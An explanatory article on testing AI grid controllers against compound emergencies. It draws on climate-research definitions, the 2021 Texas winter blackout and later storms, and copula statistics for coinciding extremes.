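# Testing AI controllers against compound emergencies

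## What compound emergencies and AI controllers are

In a compound emergency, two or more rare stressors act together or in close succession, and their combined effect does the harm. A stressor is a single condition that makes a system harder to control, such as extreme cold, a failed power line or a lost data link. An AI controller is a learned or AI-based system that repeatedly observes a physical system and chooses actions for it. The physical system might be a power grid, a microgrid (a small local grid that can run on its own) or a fleet of driverless cars. A controller that copes with each stressor alone may still fail when several occur together, so engineers who want to rely on a controller need to test it against combinations of stressors. Much of the vocabulary for such tests comes from climate research on coinciding hazards and from power grid reliability rules.

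### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. It observes a physical system, decides and acts, and the system responds. For example, a controller might run a large battery that helps hold a European grid at its normal frequency of 50 hertz, or cycles of alternating current per second. The frequency drops when customers draw more power than the plants supply. Suppose a power plant fails and the frequency sinks to 49.8 hertz. The controller reads that figure and the battery's remaining charge, computes a discharge of 40 megawatts, and sends the command. The extra power slows the fall, the sensors register a new frequency, and the controller starts again, perhaps a second later.

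Each pass through the control loop changes the readings for the next, so an error can grow. In *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2026 review of AI in power systems, Xie points out that a frequency controller's safety depends on communication delays, how equipment responds to commands and the rules for human override, as well as the accuracy of the model. Stressors can affect any of these. A storm that cuts a data link leaves the controller with old readings, and cold can weaken the battery so that it delivers too little power even when the command is correct. If both happen at once, the controller bases its commands on old readings and the battery cannot fully carry them out.

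Many AI controllers are trained with reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward or penalty after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward over time. It gets no practice with combinations of conditions that never come up in training.

### Compound events in climate research

Climate scientists took several attempts to agree on what counts as a compound event. In 2012 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, included combinations of events that are unremarkable on their own but have an extreme effect together. For example, Bevacqua, De Michele and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Studying Diverse Types of Compound Weather and Climate Events*, found that clusters of moderate rainfall often cause deep landslides in Portugal. In 2014 Leonard and colleagues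 proposed a narrower definition, which required the events to be statistically dependent, so that knowing about one changes the odds of the other. Brett, White and colleagues (2025), in *The growth in compound weather and climate event research*, object that this excludes, for instance, successive heavy rainstorms with unrelated atmospheric causes.

The definition that most researchers now use dates from 2018 and comes from Zscheischler, Westra and colleagues, in *Future climate risk from compound events*. On their account a compound event is any combination of drivers, hazards or both that contributes to risk for society or the environment. A hazard is the thing that does the damage, such as a flood or a heatwave, and a driver is whatever brings the hazard about, such as a weather pattern that stalls over a region for weeks. Two years later Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues (2020), in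 *A typology of compound weather and climate events*, sorted compound events into four types:

- In a *preconditioned* event, an existing weather or climate condition makes the damage from a hazard worse. At the same wind speed, power cuts in Britain are two to three times as likely in wet conditions, because trees uproot more easily and fall on the lines, according to Newcastle University's *New study helps improve windstorm outage predictions* (2025).
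- In a *multivariate* event, several drivers or hazards act at the same time in the same place. European grid planners worry most about spells when wind and solar output are low and demand is high, as Dubus, Troccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Climate Services to Build Climate Resilient Power Systems*, explain.
- In a *temporally compounding* event, hazards hit the same place one after another. Hurricane Beryl cut power to more than 2.2 million homes and businesses around Houston in July 2024, and a heatwave arrived days later, while hundreds of thousands were still waiting for repairs, as described in Energy Central's *Better Understanding Compound Climate Hazards is Essential for Power System Resilience*.
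- In a *spatially compounding* event, hazards in several connected places add up to one impact. A single weather system can still the wind across several countries, so that neighbours who count on importing power from each other all run short together.

The types overlap, as Zscheischler and colleagues say. Beryl brought damaging wind and flooding at once, which makes it multivariate as well. It also struck a city that was still clearing debris from a thunderstorm that had cut off 2 million people a few weeks before. For test designers, the typology is more useful as a checklist than as a way to classify events.

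Feng, Ouyang and Lin (2022), in *Tropical cyclone-blackout-heatwave compound hazard resilience in a changing climate*, had already modelled the Houston sequence of cyclone, blackout and heatwave for Harris County, which contains most of the city. They estimated the share of residents who would live through at least one such sequence of more than five days within a twenty-year period. Under a high-emissions scenario, that share rose from 0.8% to 18.2% over the century. They also found that moderate improvements to the distribution network would cut the risk substantially.

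These definitions all concern weather and climate. Broken sensors, software faults and lost communications can also disrupt a controller, so a compound emergency can pair a storm with a failure unrelated to the weather.

### Shared causes, chain reactions and coincidences

Stressors can arrive together for different reasons, and the reason matters for testing.

Sometimes one event or condition causes several stressors at once. *A typology of compound climate and weather events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020), a set of conference slides, describes how a single low-pressure system brings heavy rain to a river's catchment and a storm surge to the coast, so that both the river and the sea flood the land between them. In Texas in February 2021, a cold spell raised the demand for heating while cutting the supply of fuel and electricity.

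Sometimes one stressor triggers the next, which engineers call a cascade. For example, when an overloaded power line disconnects, its load shifts to neighbouring lines and overloads them too. Chun, Octavianti and colleagues (2024) treat cascades as a subtype of compound events in *Unravelling compound risks of hydrological extremes in a changing climate*, a paper on floods and droughts. They concede that there is no clear guidance on how short the gap between two hazards must be.

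Sometimes the events in a compound emergency are unrelated, as when a lorry hits a substation on the hottest evening of the year. The 2018 definition covers weather hazards that coincide by chance but not road accidents, and a controller has to deal with both.

To reproduce a common cause such as a cold spell, a tester has to set the temperature and let both the demand and the plant failures follow from it. Drawing the two separately would rarely produce the dangerous combination, because extremes coincide more often than their separate odds suggest. In a cascade, the later failures depend partly on what the controller does after the first one. If the tester scripts them in advance, the test can't show whether the controller would have stopped the cascade or spread it. Stressors can safely be added independently of one another only if they are unconnected. Real emergencies tend to mix these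 types. The cold that disables the plants may also overload a line on a day when another line is out for maintenance.

### Why the effects need not add up

Consider an invented grid with 10 gigawatts (GW) of spare capacity. One day it loses 6 GW of power plants. It has 4 GW to spare and nobody notices. On another day demand rises by 6 GW, and again 4 GW remain. Then both happen on the same evening. The grid now needs 12 GW and has 10, so its operators must disconnect 2 GW of customers, a measure called load shedding. As a formula, the shortfall is

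shortfall = max(0, plant lost + extra demand − spare capacity).

Each stressor alone causes no shortfall, so adding their separate shortfalls does not predict the 2 GW shortfall they cause together. Harm begins only when the combined demands on the grid pass a threshold.

A controller can make the shortfall larger. Suppose 3 of the 10 GW come from batteries, and the controller, trained on short plant failures, drains them within two hours. If the extra demand arrives in the third hour, only 7 GW of spare capacity remains and the shortfall is 5 GW. Testing either stressor alone would not reveal this problem, because 7 GW is enough to cover either one.

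Records of real power cuts suggest that combined events do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, although the comparison is rough. According to *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability*, outages of eight hours or more in 1,653 US counties were 3.4 times as common on days with one severe weather event as on days with none, and 10 times as common on days with several. If a second event added only as much excess as the first, the figure for two would be about 5.8. But some of the difference must come from the kind of weather involved. Tropical cyclones are exceptionally destructive and usually bring heavy rain, so most cyclone days count as days with several events. Long outages were 37.6 times as common as usual on cyclone days with heavy rain.

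Combined effects can also be smaller than multiplying the separate effects would suggest. Newcastle University researchers estimate that, at the same wind speed, power cuts are three to four times more likely in summer than in winter, probably because leaves catch the wind. Multiplying that by the factor for wet conditions would give a six- to twelvefold increase, but the researchers estimate only a four- to fivefold increase when all the aggravating conditions occur together, including an unusual wind direction. Because results for single stressors can overstate or understate the combined effect, researchers need to study the combination itself.

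### The N-1 criterion

Grid engineers have long used the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid with N components to survive the loss of any one of them. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sets this out in European law. As worded in the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, the rule requires the components still running to be able to accommodate the new situation "without violating operational security limits". After one failure, the grid may be unable to withstand a second until the operator restores compliance, which it must do as soon as reasonably practicable.

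The invented grid above passes this test for its power plants if no single plant supplies more than 10 GW, but it still runs short of power on the bad evening.

Planners can extend the rule to N-k, the loss of k components at once, but the number of cases grows quickly. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures to check, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so in practice planners study only a selection. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids, asked them in *Standard TPL-001-4* to study the loss of two neighbouring circuits on the same structure and a list of "extreme events". The standard let planners accept some loss of supply to customers in the double-circuit case. Its successor, *TPL-001-5.1*, also has them assess single failures during known outages, such as planned maintenance.

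These rules mostly define emergencies by the number of components lost, which suits a fallen tower better than a week of frost. Extreme cold can disable power plants in many places without bringing down a single line, and it also raises demand. American regulators have acknowledged the problem. In *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, a presentation from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, Kang (2025) traces a new planning standard for extreme heat and cold to a federal order of June 2023 and says the standard is meant to close a gap in the existing rules.

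### Scenarios, simulators and test suites

Testers can't black out a real city to see how a controller reacts, so most tests run in a simulator, a program that computes how the physical system would respond. A scenario specifies all the conditions the controller meets over the course of one test run. For a power grid, it might give the temperature, wind and demand for every hour of three days, the minute a line fails, and the period when a data link is down. A test suite is a fixed set of scenarios with a scoring rule, such as the amount of demand that goes unserved.

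In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions change the simulation, so a bad decision has consequences ten minutes later. Some evaluations instead replay recorded data and check how often the model's outputs match the right answers. The recording stays the same whatever the model does, so these evaluations can't measure the later effects of a bad decision. Xie finds that current studies still rely heavily on offline accuracy and limited simulations, with too little attention to communication delays, sensor failures and rare combinations of faults.

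### Where AI advises and where it controls

In the electricity industry, AI mostly gives advice. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported in October that utilities use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Outputs that are uneven or impossible to audit limit wider use, and one expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools that would go further by helping to manage grid operations and supporting operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*), though those operators remain in charge of the switches.

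There is much less evidence of AI running a large grid unattended. Xie writes that reinforcement-learning agents "now regulate frequency and voltage in real time", but the same review says that practical deployment still needs stress tests, closed-loop validation and fallback logic, which lets a simple rule or a human operator take over when the AI cannot handle a situation. Robotaxis are a clearer case of autonomous control. Their software steers and brakes with nobody at the wheel, and in December 2025 a blackout in San Francisco stalled a fleet of them.

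The line between advice and control is blurry. An operator who uses an AI forecast to schedule power plants will be short of reserves if the forecast is wrong about a cold snap, even though a person made every decision. New York's audit of its utilities' use of AI raised a related concern about a "growing dependency" on the technology, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

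## How cold, fuel shortage and demand combined in Texas in 2021

In February 2021 an Arctic cold front led to the largest deliberate power cuts in US history, most of them in Texas. Human operators ran the Texas grid with conventional automatic equipment, not an AI controller, and they narrowly avoided a total blackout. The event is still useful for designing tests of AI controllers because investigators reconstructed it almost minute by minute, and because assessments of the grid before the winter had been reassuring.

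The official account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC. Between 8 and 20 February, 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central states had 4,124 outages, failed starts or derates (periods of reduced output). Grid operators disconnected 23,418 megawatts (MW) of demand, adding together each operator's largest cut. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered 20,000 MW of that. For scale, a large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

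### What the cold did

On the morning of 15 February, the temperature in Dallas fell to 4°F (−16°C), compared with a normal low of 39°F (4°C) for that date. Forecasters had predicted the front, and ERCOT had sent power plants a cold-weather notice a week earlier.

The cold pushed up demand for heating. ERCOT's customers drew a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February, and ERCOT estimates that demand would have reached 76,819 MW the next day if nobody had lost power or cut back.

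Meanwhile, from the morning of 15 February until early afternoon on the 17th, an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generation was unavailable, equal to nearly half the record peak demand. Frozen equipment caused 44.2% of the outages across the region and fuel problems caused 31.4%. Another 21% came from mechanical and electrical faults, which also became more common as the temperature dropped. Gas plants made up 58% of the affected units and wind farms 27%, but coal, solar and nuclear units failed too.

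Most of the fuel problems came from gas. Wells and processing plants froze, and some companies shut their wells early to protect them. By 17 February gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana had fallen by more than half from its January average, just as households wanted more gas for heating. Companies build pipelines mainly for customers whose contracts guarantee delivery, and many power plants had no such guarantee.

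Texas could import little electricity. MISO and SPP, two neighbouring grid operators, together imported nearly 13,000 MW from milder regions further east, but ERCOT's links to other grids could carry at most 1,220 MW.

### The feedback loop between gas and electricity

Gas plants need gas to make electricity, and many gas wells and processing plants need electricity to produce gas. In Texas this mutual dependence turned a shortage into a loop:

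1. The cold cut gas production and raised the demand for both gas and electricity.
2. Gas-fired power plants ran short of fuel and produced less, on top of the plants that had frozen.
3. ERCOT ordered load shedding to keep the grid from collapsing.
4. Local utilities switched off circuits, and some of those circuits supplied gas wells and processing plants.
5. Gas production fell further, which left power plants with even less fuel and ERCOT with a larger shortage to cover.

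The utilities had lists of customers to protect from load shedding, such as hospitals and police stations, but most of the gas facilities that the investigators surveyed were not on them. ERCOT tells utilities how many megawatts to disconnect and lets them choose the circuits. It did not anticipate that its orders would reduce the gas supply.

It is uncertain how much the loop added to the emergency. Just before the load shedding began, ERCOT's plants had lost 2,435 MW to fuel problems, and by the afternoon of 16 February the figure was 6,746 MW. Outages from freezing rose earlier, from about 17,300 MW to 29,700 MW in the first twelve hours of 15 February, and then declined a little. The loop would produce a late rise in fuel problems, but the wells were also still freezing during those hours, and the storm itself had cut power to some of them. FERC and NERC say the extent of the gas facility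 outages caused by load shedding is unknown.

### How close the grid came to collapse

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 14 February, ERCOT cancelled a warning about low reserves because demand had eased after the evening peak. Around the same time, plants began to fail faster, and another 6,000 MW of outages and derates followed within about three hours.

ERCOT declared its first emergency level at 12:15 a.m. and called on customers who had agreed in advance to cut their use. That was not enough, and forced disconnections began at 1:20 a.m.

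| Time on 15 February | Frequency (Hz) | Total load shedding ordered so far (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 1:26 a.m. | 60.001 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 1:54 a.m. | 59.304 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 | 8,500 |
| 2:02 a.m. | above 60.0 | 10,500 |

For a few minutes, the first 1,000 MW seemed to have solved the problem. Then more plants failed, including five that together lost 1,712 MW in five minutes.

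Frequency came within 0.004 Hz of 59.3 Hz, the level at which relays start to disconnect customers without waiting for an operator. A second automatic threshold was more dangerous, because many power plants have relays that disconnect the plant if frequency stays below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes. Frequency stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation would have shut down, more than a quarter of what was then running, and all of ERCOT might have lost power.

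The grid was stable again by 2:30 a.m., but the shortage lasted for days. Load shedding peaked at 20,000 MW that evening, and ERCOT did not order the last of the load restored until late on 17 February.

### The assessments the grid had passed

Each autumn ERCOT forecasts its generating capacity and peak demand for the winter. In November 2020 it forecast nearly 83,000 MW of capacity and a peak of 57,699 MW, according to S&P Global's *ERCOT expects sufficient resources for the coming winter and spring* (2020). In its 2020–2021 winter assessment, NERC put ERCOT's reserve margin, the percentage by which capacity exceeds peak demand, at 49.8%, against a reference level of 13.75%.

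ERCOT also worked through several stress cases. The harshest combined a level of demand with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded and a level of outages at the 95th percentile of what ERCOT expected:

82,513 MW of capacity − 67,208 MW of demand − 13,953 MW of outages = 1,352 MW to spare.

This result was below 2,300 MW, the level ERCOT treated as a sign that it might have to declare an emergency, but every customer in this scenario still had power.

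| | ERCOT's harshest case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 67,208 MW | An estimated 76,819 MW without power cuts |
| Generation out of service | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW on average for over two days |
| Wind | Normal winter output, about 7,070 MW | Many turbines froze; their losses are part of the 34,000 MW |
| Effect of load shedding on gas supply | Not anticipated | Utilities cut power to some gas facilities |

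ERCOT considered low wind in a separate case with ordinary demand and outages. In that case, wind output was 5,279 MW below normal and the grid still had 10,919 MW to spare. ERCOT did not combine low wind with extreme demand and extreme outages in any case. FERC and NERC point out in a footnote that, by ERCOT's own figures, this combination would have produced a deficit of 3,927 MW.

That missing combination explains only part of the failure, since 3,927 MW is about a fifth of the load ERCOT had to shed. The individual values were also far too low. Demand was about 9,600 MW higher than in the harshest case, and outages were about 20,000 MW higher. ERCOT's outage figure would still have been nearly 15,000 MW too low if it had included the loss of wind.

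ERCOT based its outage figure on a cold spell on 17 January 2018 and three years of outage records, as SM Corridor News, a local news site, reported at the time. The figure was low partly because this history did not include February 2011, when an Arctic front had also forced load shedding in Texas. ERCOT also chose its values for demand and outages separately instead of deriving both from one temperature, so the assessment lacked the link that statistical models of correlated outages are meant to capture.

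The assessment also covered only the hour of peak demand, so it could not show how a fuel shortage could grow over several days or how load shedding could affect the gas supply.

Other planners had combined the stressors. NERC considered a scenario with demand based on the 2011 winter peak, low wind, and gas plants losing fuel, and warned that ERCOT might need emergency measures. MISO had calculated that high demand and high outages together would leave it 5,591 MW short, though it still did not expect supply problems that winter. Scenarios in which supply could fall short were available months before the storm, but they did not lead to enough preparation.

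### Plants that failed above their design temperature

A power plant's owner can state an ambient design temperature, the coldest air in which the plant should keep working. In 2021, 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the failed unit's stated design temperature. The units involved had a combined capacity of about 63,000 MW.

Most of the plants that froze should have been able to run, because the air was not colder than their stated limits. A simulation that switched off each plant only below its limit would have kept most of them running and missed most of the emergency. Air temperature alone is a poor guide, because wind carries heat away faster and freezing rain coats equipment in ice. FERC and NERC recommended that owners account for both. They found that 26 units in ERCOT had no winter preparation plan, despite repeated recommendations after earlier storms.

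### How the assessments changed afterwards

ERCOT's first revised scenarios were still less severe than what had just happened. In the base scenarios for the following winter, ERCOT (2021) again changed one condition at a time. It added more extreme cases, and S&P Global (2021) reported that the grid could run short in those with high outages and low renewable output. But the highest demand ERCOT considered was 72,772 MW, which S&P Global noted was about 4,000 MW below the estimate for February 2021. The worst cases had 10,000 to 19,000 MW of outages, according to People Newspapers, a Dallas publisher. ERCOT was counting on power plants to be better prepared.

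A year later ERCOT did consider high demand, plant outages and low wind together, and found that the grid could be short by 9,000 MW or more, according to MyRGV's *ERCOT says grid still vulnerable*. By the winter of 2024–25, ERCOT's estimate of extreme demand was about 91,000 MW. Texas RE, the regional reliability body, reports that the actual peak that winter was 80,376 MW.

### Later winter storms

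Three later periods of severe cold tested the reforms, though none repeated the conditions of 2021. The figures below come from FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025). The final column gives the average number of consecutive days at or below freezing at Texas weather stations.

| Event | Unplanned outages at their peak (MW) | Load shed (MW) | Days of freezing in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
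| February 2021 (Winter Storm Uri) | 61,305 | 23,418 | 6.4 |
| December 2022 (Winter Storm Elliott) | 90,500 | 5,400 | 2.2 |
| January 2025 (four named storms) | 71,022 | 0 | 0.3 to 1.7, depending on the storm |

The outage figures cover different areas, so they don't form a simple trend. The 2021 figures cover Texas and the south-central states, the Elliott figures cover part of the eastern grid, and the January 2025 figures cover most of the eastern grid and Texas. The 71,022 MW of outages in 2025 therefore came from a much larger fleet than the 61,305 MW in 2021, which suggests a real improvement. But freezing spells in Texas also lasted less than a third as long in 2025 as in 2021, so gas production had less time to decline.

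In January 2025, several grid operators also postponed or cancelled planned work on power lines earlier than in past storms, and some said that batteries had helped, according to Utility Dive.

Winter Storm Fern in January 2026 was a harder test for much of the country. *Five Winters After Uri* (Patel, 2026), in POWER Magazine, reported that grid operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts over 19 days, two of them at the highest level. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, called the storm "a near-miss event".

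Texas itself got through the storm without an energy emergency alert. Demand there peaked at 75,572 MW on 26 January (ERCOT, 2026), close to the level that the grid could not supply in 2021. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) credits compulsory winter protection for plants and power lines, larger reserves, and backup fuel at some plants. *Weatherization Overview* (Kezell, 2026) also shows progress in inspections, reporting that ERCOT had to give 75 facilities extra time to fix problems in the winter of 2022–23 and none in 2025–26. Texas also had some luck, because clouds kept parts of the state slightly warmer than forecast, and closed schools and businesses used less power. Operators had to declare a local transmission emergency, but their countermeasures prevented rotating outages (Texas RE, 2026).

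FERC and NERC published their review of the winter, *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*, in September. Outages were about as large as in January 2025, and neither the gas nor the electricity system had a significant disruption. FERC credits better preparation and emergency orders from the US energy secretary, which made extra generation available. These orders make it harder to tell how much the plants themselves had improved. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) reports that transfers of power between regions were also key to avoiding planned blackouts.

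Such transfers work only if a neighbour has power to spare and the lines can carry it. In February 2021 SPP depended on imports that crossed MISO's network. On two days MISO curtailed those imports when its own lines became overloaded, and SPP had to disconnect customers on both days.

Gas and electricity supplies are still closely tied. Goggin (2026), a consultant, testified to Congress that 25% of gas generation and 11% of coal generation were out of service when demand in SPP's territory peaked during Fern. In MISO's territory, only 7% of gas generation was out. FERC and NERC still want more gas infrastructure and better coordination between the two industries. In November 2026, NERC warned that limits on pipelines and power lines could cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England during extreme weather (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this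 winter, despite resource improvements*).

Confidence in individual plants has meanwhile grown. NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) lists 99% of winter generating capacity as operable at the extreme cold temperature calculated for each site. The figure is based on plant owners' reports, and in 2021 most of the plants that froze did so at temperatures above the limits their owners had stated. Recent winters give some reason to believe the new figure, but as of January 2025, the last month in the official comparison, Texas had not had another freeze as long as the one in 2021.

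### What a test for an AI controller would have to contain

An AI controller doing the job of ERCOT's operators that night would have had to watch frequency and reserves, call on backup resources and order load shedding. To test it on a similar emergency, engineers would need to simulate both the gas network and the power grid under the same cold spell. The simulation would need to cover several days, because fuel problems were still growing a day and a half after the load shedding began.

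The simulator would have to shed load on particular circuits. If it only subtracts 1,000 MW from demand, the controller cannot cut off a gas plant's fuel by mistake, and the test no longer includes the feedback loop. Engineers could run the same emergency with and without a map of the circuits that supply gas facilities, to see how much the controller depends on that information. A Texas law passed in June 2021 requires officials to create and update a map of the state's electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities that power plants rely on.

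ERCOT ordered 3,000 MW of load shedding at 1:50 a.m., but four minutes later total demand was slightly higher than before, at 61,590 MW. A controller that didn't allow for such delays might treat the order as failed and disconnect far more customers than necessary. Shedding too much load can itself be dangerous, since frequency may overshoot 60 Hz and trip more plants.

ERCOT also discovered after the event that some of the data had been wrong, because several companies representing power plants had not promptly updated their figures for available reserves. A test with perfect readings would leave out this stressor, which occurred alongside the cold and the plant failures.

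The grid also became more fragile as reserves ran out. At 1:18 a.m., the loss of a plant producing just 133 MW lowered frequency by 0.031 Hz because the remaining plants had little spare output. A simulator that assumes the grid always responds to outages in the same way would understate the effects of the later failures.

A fair score would compare the controller with the best physically possible result. With 34,000 MW missing, no controller could have kept everyone connected, and FERC and NERC judged that the human operators had ordered load shedding correctly. The score should also count how long each customer goes without power. Disconnecting 20,000 MW for a day cuts off the same total energy whether utilities rotate the cuts every hour or leave the same homes dark throughout, but the second is much more dangerous in freezing weather. Rotation was difficult in 2021 because utilities had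 to avoid critical customers and were supposed to keep circuits carrying a quarter of demand in reserve for automatic load shedding. They used some of those circuits anyway, which weakened the last automatic defence against a grid collapse.

A controller that performs well in a replay of February 2021 may have learned to handle only that storm. Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, was much shorter in Texas but arrived faster. Temperatures at the state's weather stations fell by an average of 28°F (16°C) within twelve hours, compared with 16°F (9°C) in 2021. A test suite needs both kinds of freeze, because a long one gradually drains fuel supplies and a sudden one leaves less time to start plants before demand rises.

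## Why extremes coincide more often than their separate odds suggest

Suppose that extreme cold, a fuel shortage at power plants and a failed data link each occur on 1% of days. If the three are independent, meaning that none of them makes the others more or less likely, their joint probability (the probability that all three occur on the same day) is the product of the separate probabilities:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

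That is one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years, and a tester could reasonably ignore it. But suppose that cold weather freezes gas wells, so that 30% of the very cold days also have a fuel shortage. On half of the days with both, power cuts bring down the data link as well. The calculation becomes

0.01 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.0015

Now the three stressors coincide on 0.15% of days, about once every 22 months, which is 1,500 times as often as if they were independent. Each still occurs on only 1% of days, so an engineer who knows only those individual rates cannot tell whether the stressors are independent.

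The second calculation uses conditional probabilities. If P(B | A) stands for the probability of B on days when A occurs, the general rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Multiplying the three separate probabilities is correct only when the conditions after the bar make no difference.

### Hot and dry summers

A simple way to measure dependence is to divide the true joint probability by the one that independence would imply:

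factor = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Climate researchers use the likelihood multiplication factor to compare how often two events coincide with how often they would if they were independent. A factor of 1 means the events are independent, a factor above 1 means they coincide more often than their separate odds suggest, and a factor below 1 means they coincide less often. The R Project's *Likelihood multiplication factor (LMF) or probability multiplication factor (PMF)* documents a program that computes the factor for dry and hot periods.

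Zscheischler and Seneviratne found that hot and dry summers coincide two to four times as often as they would if they were independent, and up to five times as often in the American Midwest (ETH Zurich, *Concurrent hot and dry summers more common in future*, 2017). A very hot summer and a very dry one that each come once in ten years would coincide once a century if they were independent. At three times that rate, they coincide about once every 33 years.

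Factors from different studies are hard to compare because the largest possible factor depends on how rare the events are. Two events that each happen in 10% of summers can't coincide in more than 10% of them, so their factor can't exceed 10. For two events that each occur on 1% of days, the limit is 100, and for three such events it is 10,000. A factor of four therefore indicates a fairly strong link between events that each happen in one summer in ten, but a weak link between events that each happen on one day in a thousand.

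Hot, dry summers also strain power grids that depend on rivers. In *Compound climate events transform electrical power shortfall risk in the Pacific Northwest*, Turner, Voisin and colleagues (2019) simulated the region's power supply in the summer of 2035, with climate change raising peak demand and reducing hydropower. The two changes together caused about twice as many extra shortfalls as the total from simulating each one alone.

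### Copulas

The multiplication factor describes dependence at one pair of thresholds. Statisticians describe dependence at every level, from ordinary days to the worst ones, with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one.

The first step is to replace each measurement with its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. If demand on some day is higher than on 99% of days, its rank is 0.99. Plant outages get ranks in the same way. The copula C then gives the probability that both ranks, U and V, are at or below chosen values u and v:

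C(u, v) = P(U ≤ u and V ≤ v)

If demand and outages are independent, C(u, v) is u × v. The ranks have no units, so an analyst can first model each variable with whatever distribution fits it best and then model the link between them. In *Gaussian copula modeling of extreme cold and weak-wind events over Europe*, Tedesco, Lenkoski and colleagues (2023) see this as the main advantage of copulas, because the distribution of one variable is much easier to estimate than the joint distribution of several.

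The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the bell-shaped normal distribution. For two variables it has a single parameter, the correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1:

C(u, v) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rank into the matching point on a normal curve, and Φ_ρ is the joint distribution of two normal variables with correlation ρ.

The Student-t copula has a second parameter, the degrees of freedom ν. To generate a pair of Student-t values, one can draw two correlated normal values and divide both by the same random number. Occasionally that number is close to zero, and both values become extreme at once. The shared divisor acts like a common cause, such as a cold spell that affects both demand and power plants. When ν is small, the divisor varies a lot. As ν grows, the divisor approaches 1 and the Student-t copula approaches the Gaussian one.

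### Tail dependence

The tail dependence coefficient measures how often one variable is extreme when the other is, as the definition of "extreme" becomes stricter and stricter. For high values, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) defines it as

λ = lim (q → 1) P(U > q | V > q) = lim (q → 1) [1 − 2q + C(q, q)] / (1 − q)

The numerator, the probability that both ranks are above q, equals 1 − 2q + C(q, q). U and V each have probability q of being at or below the threshold, so we subtract q twice. This counts the cases where both are at or below it twice, so we add back their probability, C(q, q). For independent variables C(q, q) = q², so the fraction simplifies to 1 − q, which goes to zero as q approaches 1.

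The coefficient is also zero for the Gaussian copula, for any correlation below 1. For the Student-t copula, *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives

λ = 2 T[−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))]

where T is the cumulative distribution function of a Student-t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With a correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, the square root is 1.29 and λ is 25.3%. However extreme the first variable becomes, there is still about a one-in-four chance that the second is equally extreme.

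The table below compares the two copulas at that correlation. A value is extreme at the 99% level if the variable exceeds it on 1% of days, and at the 99.9% level if the variable exceeds it on 0.1% of days.

| | Independent | Gaussian copula | Student-t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the second variable is extreme when the first is, 99% level | 1% | 12.9% | 28.8% |
| Average time between days with both | 27 years | 2.1 years | 11 months |
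| Chance that the second variable is extreme when the first is, 99.9% level | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| Average time between days with both | 2,700 years | 50 years | 10 years |

*Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012) explains that the Gaussian and Student-t copulas are close in the centre of the distribution and converge in the tails only as ν increases. When demand is above its median, for instance, both give a 66.7% chance that outages are above theirs. But the Student-t copula produces joint extremes about twice as often as the Gaussian at the 99% level, and almost five times as often at the 99.9% level. An analyst who picks the Gaussian because it fits most of the data well could badly underestimate how often extremes coincide.

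*Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out that zero tail dependence does not mean independence. At the 99.9% level, the Gaussian copula still makes a joint extreme 54 times as likely as independence does. It models extremes that share a cause poorly, but it is much better than multiplying their separate odds.

Correlation alone doesn't determine which copula is right. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* notes that two variables joined by a Student-t copula have tail dependence at every correlation above −1. With four degrees of freedom and zero correlation, λ is still 7.6%. A planner who finds no correlation between two stressors and treats them as independent may therefore underestimate how often their extremes coincide.

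Two variables can also be more dependent at one extreme than at the other. In the Gaussian and Student-t copulas, dependence is the same among very high values as among very low ones, but others, such as the Hüsler–Reiss copula, have tail dependence only at the top. Such a copula may suit demand and plant outages better, since a hard freeze raises both and there is no obvious reason for unusually low demand to coincide with unusually few outages.

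### Power plants that fail together

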